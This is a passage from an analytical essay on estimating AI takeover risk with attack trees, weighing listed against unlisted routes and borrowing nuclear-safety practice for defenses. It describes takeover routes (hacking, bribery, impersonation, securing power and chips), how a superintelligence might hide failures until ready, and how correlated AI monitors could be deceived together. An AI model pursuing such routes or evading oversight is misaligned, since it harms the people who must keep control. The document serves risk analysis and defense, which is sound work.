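Some researchers avoid the problem by not estimating a total probability. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction, and say that blocking one pathway doesn't justify a claim about overall risk until someone has examined the alternatives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from cause to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, also without probabilities. Each map follows an example scenario and doesn't try to cover every route.

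Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, which can reveal missing branches. For example, Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but none of the six threats in the bowtie assessment is a branch for gradual loss. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. Chin chose the six catastrophes from those commonly discussed in the literature, and the bowtie's threats come from the same field's writing, so both would miss a route that nobody in the field has thought of.

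## Whether missing routes dominate the estimate for a superintelligence

A superintelligence might well take over by a route that nobody in the field has thought of. Some people who write about AI risk expect such routes to account for most of the danger, which would make any total based on listed routes nearly irrelevant. The published attack trees don't show whether this is true, because none of them includes an estimate of the risk from unlisted routes.

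### When the residual dominates

In this section, P_K and P_U are the chances of success for a superintelligence that already exists and is trying to take over. They leave out the chance that somebody builds one and the chance that it wants control. We can rewrite the OR formula as a sum:

P_T = P_K + (1 − P_K) P_U.

The second term is what the residual branch adds to the total. It is the chance that every listed route fails and an unlisted one works. The residual dominates when this term is larger than P_K:

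(1 − P_K) P_U > P_K, or equivalently P_U > P_K / (1 − P_K).

This is the same as a completeness factor below 0.5. The table holds P_U at 0.5 and varies P_K.

| P_K | Added by the residual | Total | Residual's share of the total | P_U needed to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 90% | above 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 67% | above 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 43% | above 0.67 |
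| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% | impossible |

Unlisted routes can therefore dominate the estimate only if the listed routes look weak. Once P_K reaches 0.5, no value of P_U is high enough. Hacking and persuasion are on nearly everyone's list, so someone who thinks a superintelligence could easily win by those routes has reason to expect a high total, but can't also hold that unlisted routes supply most of it.

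Unlisted routes can be dangerous even when they add little to the estimate, because the formula attributes to the listed routes every case in which both kinds would work. If P_K and P_U are both 0.9, the unlisted routes add only 0.09, but a defender who blocked every listed route would still face a 0.9 chance of losing.

### Predicting the win without the moves

The best-known argument for a high P_U comes from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell the two apart by their moves, and his best guess for either player is whatever move looks best to him. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that the car will get there without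 being able to predict a single turn.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this also holds in the real world. It says that the smarter an AI is, the harder its actions are to predict, and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show why a list of moves can't capture this kind of belief. Suppose you assign probabilities to the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, in every position. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should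 expect to lose faster, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

An attack tree combines the analyst's beliefs about individual steps, so it can't represent her belief that the attacker will find something better than any step she listed. In the chess argument, she estimates P_T directly, as Everett and Dezfuli do for rockets, without estimating the steps. If she is 90% sure that a superintelligence would win, and her listed routes have a combined probability of 0.05, then P_U is 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.89.

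For Deep Blue or Kasparov, that direct estimate rests on a long record of games. Takeovers have no such record, so the estimate has to rest on what we know about the player and the setting. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the passenger must know that his friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. The car also has to run and the roads have to be open. The setting is easy to overlook in chess because both sides start with equal forces, but a program that starts with only its king can't checkmate anyone, however well it plays.

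The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* makes a similar argument about a real-time strategy game. It accepts that a superintelligence would easily win from an equal start, but argues that great human players would probably win consistently if they could begin 30 seconds earlier. Nobody has run that match, but the argument shows that the chess comparison assumes the AI has a winning line from its starting position.

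### Many paths in a large space

A different argument starts from the number of ways a takeover could happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the underlying rule that if any one of several conditions is enough for a disaster, the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

Kaj Sotala has made this case in the most detail. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans and notes that more than one could occur together. For example, an AI that had slowly gathered power could also find a way to become much more capable all at once. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) adds that an AI might not need to be superintelligent in every respect if it had one crucial capability, and lists social manipulation, cyberwarfare, biological warfare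 and "something else" as candidates. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it for profit, out of desperation or because they trusted it. It could even stay officially confined while a company followed all of its advice.

This is a good argument for a high total, but most of it supports P_K. An analyst can add any route Sotala names to her tree, so only "something else" belongs to the residual. The named routes support a higher P_U indirectly, because if a careful author keeps finding new kinds of route, there are probably more.

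The tree also contains an AND gate, because an AI needs both a crucial capability and the freedom to use it. If its chance of getting that freedom is 0.3, its overall chance of success can't exceed 0.3, however many capabilities we add.

Other disjunctive arguments make different claims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI has many separate advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that several of them would each be enough for AI to quickly outperform us. That supports the claim that the attacker will search better than we do, but not the claim that there is a route for it to find. Nate Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022, posted as So8res) puts the chance of ruin above 90% because so many things have to go right in technical research, in AI companies and in the wider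 world. Soares admits that these are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of each going right.

A commenter on that post, titotal, objects that the post treats an AI's victory over humanity as almost certain without stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger replies that human reasoning is poor at tasks it didn't evolve for, and cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This is strong evidence that people can miss a great deal in a game they have studied for centuries, but AlphaGo Zero knew the exact rules and could lose practice games without consequence.

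The last part of the case is that the real world offers far more strategies than people could have explored. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* concedes that the comparison with chess matters only if the space of strategies is large and complex, but says the real world easily meets that condition. Its list of what a superintelligence could do includes making money, persuading people, hacking and building new weapons, and ends with "things we’ve never thought of at all". *What is Vinge’s principle?* calls a domain rich if it is too complicated for an agent at a given level of intelligence to make perfect decisions. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, since most people learn to force a draw and a superintelligence could do no better.

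The world is more complicated than tic-tac-toe, so an attack tree may omit both routes that would help a superintelligence and obstacles that would hinder it. We can't infer from that complexity alone which are more common.

Taken together, these arguments rest on three premises:

- **Existence:** there is at least one workable route that nobody has listed.
- **Search:** if so, the attacker finds such a route in time.
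- **Execution:** if it finds one, it can carry it out with the resources it has or can get.

Because each premise is conditional on the ones above it, P_U is the product of their probabilities. If each has a probability of 0.8, P_U is about 0.51. At 0.5 each it is 0.125, and at 0.3 each it is 0.027. When the listed routes come to 0.05, the residual dominates once it reaches 0.053, so even fairly weak confidence in the premises is enough.

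### Obstacles that nobody listed

Analysts forget requirements as well as routes, and forgetting a requirement makes them overestimate the risk. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people who expect an AI takeover overlook how much success depends on things other than intelligence. An AI may have no money, legal rights or allies, and people may not trust it. Grace sees no reason to assume that greater intelligence eventually outweighs these disadvantages. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

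Much of human power also belongs to societies rather than individuals. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match what a whole society can do.

The people it opposes will also become more capable. Grace points out that the right comparison is with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI artist would have been far faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person with an image generator in late 2022. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers the view that people will notice and fix smaller problems as they arise, as they have with most technologies. Nielsen expects this to work in the short term but doubts that institutions can keep up with sudden jumps in capability. Even experts can misjudge such a jump. Admiral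 William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

These are good reasons to lower the total, but they weaken the claim of dominance less. Suppose P_K is 0.05 and P_U is 0.5, and we then find that every route, listed or not, needs one further step with a 0.4 chance of success. The total falls from 0.525 to 0.21, but the residual still supplies 90% of it. The listed routes would contribute more than the unlisted ones only if obstacles reduced the unlisted routes' chances of success much more sharply.

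Missing routes might dominate the estimate to some extent. Somebody has usually thought about whether a listed route could work, while many unexamined ideas would fail on the details. But an attacker that searches well can discard the unworkable ones before it acts and choose a route with few obstacles. Defenders can prepare specifically only for the routes they have thought of, which lowers P_K more than P_U.

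Grace's evidence is also mostly about modest differences in ability. She thinks AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. The definition of superintelligence used here allows for most of that range. Much of the disagreement about P_U may come from people imagining different levels of capability within it.

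The attacker may also act before it is strong enough. Sotala notes that an AI with rivals may take even a slim chance, because another AI could move first. An early attempt would be less likely to succeed by any route, listed or unlisted.

### Routes that fail together

Having many routes helps an attacker much less if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose there are twenty unlisted routes, each with a 0.05 chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. Now suppose all twenty require the AI to secure its own supply of power, chips and machines, which it has a 0.1 chance of doing. If it succeeds, each route has an independent 0.5 chance of working. Each route still has a 0.05 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 0.1.

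Routes to a takeover share some obvious needs, which is a serious problem for the argument from many paths. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* observes that an AI in a small data center in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however intelligent it was, and that an AI in seventeenth-century London would also be severely constrained. A takeover becomes conceivable only in a connected society, where strangers can rent computing power and an AI can impersonate people on a screen.

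Skeptics of a fast takeover put the most weight on supply lines. Data centers need electricity from a grid that people maintain, and chips and robots come from long chains of suppliers. An AI that wrecked the economy could lose its own electricity within weeks. Unless it could invent something like self-replicating nanotechnology, replacing those supply lines might take it a year or more of physical work, during which people could notice and respond.

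Those who think a fast takeover is feasible answer that an AI could hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into doing the physical work. Some add that after a collapse, a few robots with solar panels could scavenge chips and gradually rebuild. The rebuilding scenario assumes that the robots can maintain themselves without a working economy, which nobody has demonstrated. A takeover that never breaks the supply lines is more plausible. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies and governments hand one function after another to AI because it benefits them, until they depend on it. People would keep running the power plants, and the AI would need no factories of its own. But that route is already on the list, so it adds to P_K.

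The tree can also omit ways to meet a shared need. In the example with twenty routes, suppose the AI has an unlisted way to secure its supplies that works 30% of the time. Its chance of securing them rises from 0.1 to 0.37, and the combined chance of the twenty routes rises by nearly the same amount. Adding this one missing branch raises the estimate more than adding a hundred new routes that all depend on those supplies.

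Still, if every route to takeover requires a step whose probability is firmly established as low, that step caps the total probability, however many routes there are. It can also prevent the missing routes from dominating the estimate. Suppose the shared step has a probability of 0.1, and the analyst's 0.05 for her listed routes already includes that step. The unlisted routes can then add at most another 0.05, so they can't dominate, even if the AI finds every one of them. In general, missing routes can dominate only if the listed routes total less than half the probability of the shared step. The argument therefore depends on whether any step is truly unavoidable, which an analyst who names one has to show.

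### Where better search stops helping

The search premise fails wherever more intelligence would reveal nothing useful. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with three games. In tic-tac-toe, people already play perfectly. In chess, computers have shown how far from perfect we are. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead because the ball's motion is chaotic, meaning tiny errors grow exponentially.

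Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows roughly fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to about two centimeters after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's position five times more precisely extends the prediction by one bounce, and measuring it 625 times more precisely extends it by only four. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the same reasoning to the weather, where detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about 10 days. They argue that such limits hold for any intelligence, and that some human behavior may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely.

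This rules out some of the more dramatic stories. AI Impacts describes one in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events ending with factories making weapons to kill everyone. No intelligence could predict such a chain. Missing information is another limit. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* notes that data about places like North Korea is hard to collect, and an AI can't make up for that by thinking harder.

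*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies to the argument from chaos that the same reasoning would seem to rule out human planning, which clearly works. To show that better search adds little, a skeptic would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the regularities a planner could exploit. An attacker can also avoid chaotic systems or control them. For example, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic. AI Impacts says that even in pinball, a player can aim for the less chaotic parts of the board.

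Long plans can also work without long-range predictions. The friend driving to the airport doesn't need to know in advance what every traffic light will show, because he can change his route on the way. Chaos rules out plans that nobody can correct once they are under way, which a sensible attacker would avoid anyway. Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that there are undoubtedly many tasks where AI could greatly surpass people.

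The need for experiments probably limits an attacker more than chaos does. Trial and error is much easier in software than elsewhere, and nobody can rehearse a takeover of the real world. The search premise is therefore strongest for software and other routes that an attacker can work out by reasoning, and weakest for routes that need new physical technology or depend on how large groups of people will react.

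Nintil raises a different doubt about how much remains to be found, arguing that we now roughly know the laws of physics. People who think we can't imagine a superintelligence's methods often cite air conditioning, which someone in the tenth century would never have listed as a way to cool a room. Nintil answers that this example works only because the physics was unknown then. It considers the high-level steps of a takeover fairly easy to foresee. The AI would acquire resources and protect itself, at first by hacking, bribing and impersonating people, and later by giving people orders and perhaps building robots. Nintil doesn't call this list complete, but thinks a fairly complete one "is not unimaginable".

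Chess players had known the rules for centuries, and computers still surprised them with new strategies. But Nintil is probably right about the broad headings, and the claim that missing routes dominate the estimate is ambiguous because it depends on how broad the tree's branches are. A branch called "hack the target" would have covered even the unplanned route into the Zero Energy network. A tree with a dozen headings this broad leaves very little for the residual, while a tree of specific methods omits most of what a superintelligence might do.

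The danger and the correct total probability are the same whether the tree's branches are specific or broad. Specific branches leave the probability of unknown methods in P_U, while broad ones include it in P_K, provided that the analyst's figure for hacking allows for undiscovered flaws. If it doesn't, she has left out the same routes, and the omission is harder to notice because the tree has no separate branch for them. The claim that missing routes dominate is therefore about a particular tree, and its meaning is clear only when we know how finely that tree divides the possibilities.

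### An argument that could support any number

It is easy to argue for dominance in a way that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticized. He discusses claims about the far future, such as that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon drop and stay low for a million years or more. Defenders often say that such claims deserve a probability of at least 1% or so, and that this is enough because the stakes are enormous. Thorstad objects that the 1% also needs an argument. Anyone can invent a high-stakes scenario, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most such scenarios deserve a probability very close to zero because they compete with countless others.

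An appeal to unlisted routes can go wrong in the same way. "It would think of something" sounds equally convincing for an AI in a modern data center and for one in the Amazon jungle with no connection to anything. The conclusion is wrong for the jungle, so the phrase alone can't justify it for the data center. A defender could also say that people, with AI to help them, would think of something. Without further argument, neither claim supports a numerical estimate.

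One part of Thorstad's reasoning doesn't apply to attack trees. Competing scenarios for the far future have to share a total probability of 1, so most of them must be very unlikely. Routes under an OR gate don't have this constraint, because more than one can work. The residual is also the claim that at least one of a huge set of unmodeled routes works, which can be likely even if each route is unlikely to work.

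However, Thorstad's warning about repeating the move applies here, because the argument for dominance depends on three premises, and somebody might defend each by saying only that its probability can't be negligible. If that justifies a probability of 0.1 for each, P_U is 0.001. With P_K at 0.05, the listed routes would then supply about 98% of the total. An analyst who claims that the residual dominates has to argue for much higher probabilities, with separate evidence for each premise.

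The existence and search premises have some support, at least for software, because engineers' lists have missed important causes in the past and AI models have found ways into systems that experts had reviewed. The execution premise has the least support, because no test has measured whether an AI could turn a clever plan into lasting control. Nielsen describes the debate as still at the stage of toy models and compares it to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Nielsen finds the scenarios worrying enough to act on, but the comparison suggests that confident values for P_U, high or low, are premature.

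### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who says that unlisted routes matter for a superintelligence could mean that P_U isn't small, that it outweighs the listed routes, or that it is close to 1. These claims need very different evidence.

An analyst can conclude that P_U isn't small with only moderate confidence in each premise, without assuming that the AI can do almost anything. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 for existence, search and execution give 0.075, which few people would ignore for an event like this. But she does need some positive reason to think that execution is possible, because a near-zero probability of execution makes P_U near zero however many clever plans exist.

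The claim that unlisted routes outweigh listed ones can be true even when the danger is tiny. If P_K is 0.001 and P_U is 0.002, the residual dominates a total of about 0.003. The claim can also be false when the danger is extreme, as in the row of the table where P_K is 0.9. To support it, an analyst needs a tree with specific routes, a reason to think those routes would mostly fail, and a reason to think that whatever makes them fail wouldn't also stop the unlisted ones. The last is the hardest to provide. If the listed routes look weak because defenders have blocked them one by one, the unlisted ones may be untouched. But if the listed routes look weak because no AI could secure its own power and chips, the unlisted ones probably have the same weakness.

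A P_U near 1 requires far more. For P_U to reach 0.95, the three premises need an average probability of about 0.98. The routes can't share a requirement that the AI has a substantial chance of failing to meet, and defenders who respond during the attempt must almost never succeed. The chess comparison is the main support for this much confidence. It is convincing when the stronger player starts with enough pieces, as a superintelligence might after people have spent years handing it control of companies and infrastructure. It is much less convincing for an AI that has just appeared in a data center that other people own and can switch off.

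Even if P_U were 1, takeover would not be certain, because somebody would still have to build such an AI and the AI would have to try to take control. If the chance that both happen is 0.2, the overall risk can't exceed 0.2, however many routes are missing from the tree.

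## What an incomplete tree can still be used for

An analyst who can't settle on a value for P_U can still learn something from her tree. How much depends on the question, because a single missing route can overturn some conclusions and has no effect on others.

### Claims about the total

A claim that a system is safe, such as "the total risk is below 0.2", covers every route, so it requires an upper limit on P_U as well as on P_K, but not a complete list of routes. Tosoni, Salo and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, judge a set of scenarios by whether it allows a conclusive statement about safety, which they test by calculating bounds on the probability that a repository exceeds its safety threshold. By that standard, a tree is complete enough for a limit of 0.2 if the analyst can defend a range of 0.12 to 0.18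 for the total risk, but not if her range is 0.12 to 0.4. For a superintelligence, nobody has evidence that would justify a low upper limit, so a tree can't support a safety claim by itself.

A lower bound needs much less, because extra routes can only give the attacker more ways to succeed, so P_T can't be smaller than P_K. In the three-route tree, the listed routes alone come to 0.097, so an owner who will accept no more than 0.04 can reject the system. This holds only if the leaf probabilities aren't overestimated and every listed route includes all its required steps. The 0.097 also assumes that the routes are independent. If they all tend to work in the same cases, their combined probability could be as low as 0.05, the probability of the best route. An analyst who wants a bound that holds however much the routes overlap should use 0.05.

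The most reliable lower bounds come from demonstrations. A red team that gets in has shown that its route has no missing step, at least under the conditions of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes against Zero Energy are evidence of this kind. Most leaf probabilities in trees of AI takeover are guesses, so the trees' totals are much less reliable lower bounds.

Finding weak points doesn't require a complete tree either. An unlocked window needs locking even if the analyst forgot about the roof. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) quotes a similar point about reactors, made in 1959 by Clifford Beck of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He conceded that nobody could be sure of having examined every potential accident, but said that the search "often contributes substantially to the safety of a facility".

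### Comparing two defenses

An analyst can rank two defenses without knowing P_U, as long as neither defense changes it. The attacker's chance of failing is the chance that all the listed routes fail, multiplied by 1 − P_U. That second factor is then the same for both defenses, so it can't change their order.

The table starts from the three-route tree with a P_U of 0.10.

| Defense | P_U afterward | Total risk |
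|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.187 |
| Block the 0.05 route | 0.10 | 0.144 |
| Block the 0.03 route | 0.10 | 0.162 |
| Block the 0.05 route, and the attacker searches elsewhere | 0.145 | 0.187 |
| Block the 0.03 route in a way that also halves P_U | 0.05 | 0.116 |

If P_U stays at 0.10, blocking the largest listed route is the better choice. But an attacker who would have used that route may now spend the time looking for another. If the extra searching raises P_U to 0.145, blocking the route gains nothing. If blocking the smaller route wouldn't have prompted the same search, it becomes the better choice once P_U passes about 0.12. In the last row, by contrast, the defense against a smaller route is better because it also works against routes nobody listed.

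A defender shouldn't count on the full reduction from 0.187 to 0.144. Some attackers may give up or choose another target after the repair, but one who wants this particular target and has plenty of time will probably look for another way in. The defender can test for this by having a red team attack again after the repair.

Nuclear regulators rely on comparisons too. Under the NRC's guidance on license changes, an owner doesn't have to assess a plant's total risk if the proposed change lowers it. This is reasonable for accidents, because repairing a valve doesn't make a pump more likely to fail. But an attacker can respond to the change in ways that increase the part of the risk the analyst left out.

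### Defenses that don't depend on the list

Some defenses work against routes the defender has never thought of. One is to guard a point that every route must pass through. If thieves have to carry stolen documents out of a building, searching every bag at the exit helps however they got in.

A defender can also limit the damage. In the earlier example, a successful break-in would cost a company $50 million, so a total risk of 0.187 gives an average loss of about $9.4 million. If the company divides its records among five separate systems, so that an intruder can reach only one of them, the average loss falls to about $1.9 million. The company can do this without knowing the intruder's route, but the lower figure holds only if the same method won't open all five systems.

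Defenders can also look for the effects of an attack instead of its methods. A bank that compares its accounts every night can notice missing money whether the thief used a stolen password or an unknown bug. If the check catches 80% of thefts in time to reverse them, the chance of a lasting loss falls from 0.187 to about 0.037. A more skilled thief might also falsify the records, so a detection rate measured on ordinary thieves would be too high for such a thief.

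Recovery reserves, such as offline backups and spare equipment, are useful after many kinds of failure. *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC* (Siu, 2020) quotes the testimony of Masao Yoshida, who managed the Fukushima Daiichi plant during the 2011 accident. Yoshida never opened the accident management manual. Workers used a fire engine to pump water toward a reactor, but it ran out of fuel when they needed it. Equipment like a fire engine is valuable because it isn't tied to one scenario, but it also needs its own supplies, such as fuel.

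Trees can hide the value of such reserves. Siu criticizes "game over" modeling, in which analysts treat a plant as lost once certain systems fail. In one analysis of a US plant that loses all power and whose operators take no action, core damage starts after an hour. At two of the Fukushima reactors, it started after 52 and 89 hours. Planners who see only the one-hour figure may not train anyone to use the time beyond it. Barrett and Baum's tree has no steps after containment fails, so it also leaves out people's chance to respond.

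### Testing whether a requirement is really shared

The claim that every route needs this step also covers routes that nobody has listed, so it may be wrong. The bag search, for example, would not stop a thief who photographs the documents.

Suppose a defender has lowered the probability of a shared step to 0.02 and is 90% sure that every route needs it. If she is wrong, the attacker's chance of success could be anything up to 1. Her upper limit on the total is therefore

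0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118.

Most of this limit comes from the 10% chance that some route avoids the step. Making the step ten times harder would lower the limit only to about 0.102, so the defender would gain more by checking whether every route really requires the step.

The safest requirements to rely on are those that follow from the definition of the goal, but these are often too general to block. For a takeover, "the AI needs an internet connection" would be easy to act on, but it is probably false, since a confined AI could gain influence through people who follow its advice. "The AI has to affect something outside its computer" is almost certainly true, but blocking that would mean not using the AI at all. "The AI needs hardware and electricity" lies between the two. It is true of any software, but to use it, the defender has to know which machines the AI is running on and be able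 to switch them off.

A red team can test a supposed requirement by trying to reach the goal without it. A single success shows that it isn't required. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that it is, since a more capable attacker might still find a way around it.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system, as described in a model, always has a certain property. A common method is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false.

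For example, the designers of a payment system may want it never to release money without two approvals. They first prove that the system starts with no unapproved payments released. They then prove that each operation the system allows preserves this condition. Then no sequence of operations in the model can break the rule, including sequences nobody imagined.

The proof covers only the model. An attacker could bribe both approvers or exploit a processor fault that the designers assumed would not occur. The proven property may also be the wrong one, for instance if one person can hold two approver accounts. Verification replaces an open-ended search for attacks with a list of assumptions. That list is usually shorter and easier to check than a list of possible attacks, but it can be incomplete too.

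An analyst can still lower P_U for the part the proof covers. Suppose her P_U is 0.10 and includes software flaws that on their own would have a probability of 0.07. If the proof rules out those flaws and its assumptions hold, P_U falls to about 0.03 and the total for the three-route tree falls from 0.187 to about 0.126. For a takeover, a proof like this could strengthen a particular barrier, such as the software that isolates an AI from a network, but nobody has a model of society that would let them prove the same thing about every route.

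### How nuclear regulators act on what is missing

Nuclear regulators have to make decisions with incomplete models. In NUREG-1855, Drouin and colleagues give a plant's owner three ways to deal with a known omission: add the missing part to the model, change the proposal so that the omission no longer matters, or show that the missing risk is too small to affect the decision. For example, if the model doesn't cover periods when the reactor is shut down, the owner can limit the proposal to equipment that has no role during a shutdown.

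Screening means showing that the missing risk is small. Sometimes it requires no arithmetic, as with an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Otherwise, the analyst can try a bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible likelihood. She might assume that nobody puts out any fire in a room and that every fire destroys all the equipment there. If the resulting risk is still negligible, she can leave those fires out of the detailed model.

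This is a strong method for known hazards, but Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis, so an attack that no expert would believe falls outside the bound. Experts can also dismiss a hazard that later proves important. Siu notes that US guidance before the Fukushima accident let analysts screen out external floods based on a plant's design. A storm had already flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999, disabling safety pumps and cutting off access to the site.

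For omissions that nobody knows about, the NRC considers it "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine the size of the missing risk. It relies on three other protections:

- **Defense in depth** means several layers of protection, so that one unexpected failure isn't enough to cause a disaster. The layers are a robust design, prevention of core damage, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public through measures such as evacuation.
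- **Safety margins** are extra capacity beyond what the calculations call for.
- **Monitoring and correction** should reveal a decline long before it threatens public health.

Monitoring can partly replace a missing model. When owners relax the special requirements for some equipment, there is no agreed way to predict how much less reliable it will become. Drouin and colleagues describe a procedure in which the owner assumes failures will increase by a certain factor, shows that the added risk would be small, and then monitors the equipment to check that the actual increase stays below that factor.

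Inspection can also reveal a problem the model left out. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives the example of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where boric acid severely corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. According to Siu, analyses of vessel failure at the time focused on crack growth. The plant found the corrosion before it led to an accident.

The numerical result is only one part of the decision. NRC staff ask for more justification as the calculated risk approaches the limit, and less if it is about a tenth of the limit. A tenfold margin would have covered the highest ratio of total to known risk in the early rocket record. No comparable record shows how large a margin would be enough for a superhuman attacker.

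### What carries over when the first failure may be final

Defense in depth is the most useful of these protections against a takeover because it can stop an attack before the damage becomes permanent. But the last of the nuclear layers, protecting the public after a radioactive release, has no obvious equivalent once an AI has lasting control, so all the protection has to come earlier.

The layers also have to fail separately. The NRC recommends equipment that works on different principles or comes from different manufacturers, and it acknowledges that some accidents threaten several barriers at once. A superintelligence could attack several at once on purpose. Three monitoring systems built from the same AI model would be little better than one if the same deception fooled them all, whereas a physical power switch would fail for different reasons.

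Safety margins are still useful where a defender knows which quantity is dangerous. A developer could stop giving an AI more access well before tests suggest that it could misuse that access. This gives some protection if the tests understate the AI's ability, but a margin on one measure doesn't help if the danger comes from an ability that nobody measured.

Monitoring and correction depend on smaller failures coming first, and the nuclear record gives some hope that they will. Siu lists an earlier warning for each of the three best-known reactor accidents, although the warnings didn't prevent them. Davis-Besse had an incident in 1977, before Three Mile Island; Leningrad had one in 1975, before Chernobyl; and the Blayais flood came before Fukushima.

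Weaker AI systems may give similar warnings, and the models that reached real systems during security evaluations in 2026 arguably already have. These warnings are useful only if people act on them while they can still correct the systems. A superintelligence planning a takeover would also have a reason to avoid visible failures until it was ready. Developers should therefore learn as much as possible from systems that are too weak to hide their mistakes.

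### The case against drawing a tree at all

A critic could accept all this and still object that trees do more harm than good here. If a defender blocks every listed route in the example, P_K falls to zero, and a tree without a residual branch gives a risk of zero. But P_U is still 0.10, so an attacker succeeds one time in ten. Listed branches also attract effort, because each has a name and a number that a defender can try to reduce.

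The NRC warns of a similar problem with ready-made lists of reactor accidents. People tend to ask which listed events apply to their design but not what the list is missing. They may also carry over assumptions from older designs without noticing. The 2026 guide therefore recommends that designers start the search with "a blank sheet of paper" and a team of at least three people.

The main reply is that intuition also omits routes, and its omissions are harder to see. Early US nuclear regulators relied largely on judgment. Edward Teller, who chaired their first reactor safety committee, described asking each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. The committee then tried to imagine a worse one. This was a sensible way to search, but a conclusion that rests on judgment alone gives an outsider little to check. With an attack tree, any reader can point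 out a missing route, such as entry through the roof.

Intuition can also make unknown gaps seem too large or too small. Siu describes people exaggerating them out of "fear of the dark" and ignoring them because they are out of sight. If an expert just says that a system is safe or doomed, nobody can tell how much weight the expert gave to unlisted routes.

This is a convincing argument for writing the routes down, but a weaker one for calculating a total from them. It also doesn't show that a larger tree is worth more than another red team exercise or better backups. A defender could address the critic's second worry by reserving part of her budget for defenses that don't belong to any branch.

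### How to report the result

An analyst who publishes a total should show the residual branch in the diagram, with its own value or range, even if she can't justify a precise figure. She should also say how good an attacker the value assumes at finding attacks. "P_U = 0.05" means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker is a burglar, a professional red team or an AI that searches better than both.

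The results should cover a range of values, with separate estimates of both P_K and P_U for each kind of attacker. Such a report might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Attacker | P_K | P_U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional burglars | 0.097 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
| The strongest available red team | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| An AI that searches better than any red team | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.28 to 0.90 |

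The analyst can also give the value of P_U at which the decision would change, so that readers can compare it with their own estimates. When somebody later discovers a missing route, the analyst should record it with the date and the version of the tree. Over time, these records would show how much her trees tend to leave out, at least for attackers whose methods are discovered.

If the owner in this example will accept a total risk of up to 0.5, the ranges are narrow enough to decide whether the system is acceptable against the burglars and the red team, but not against the AI. With a limit of 0.2, they are narrow enough to decide for all three, because at every value in the table the system is acceptable against the burglars and unacceptable against the red team and the AI.
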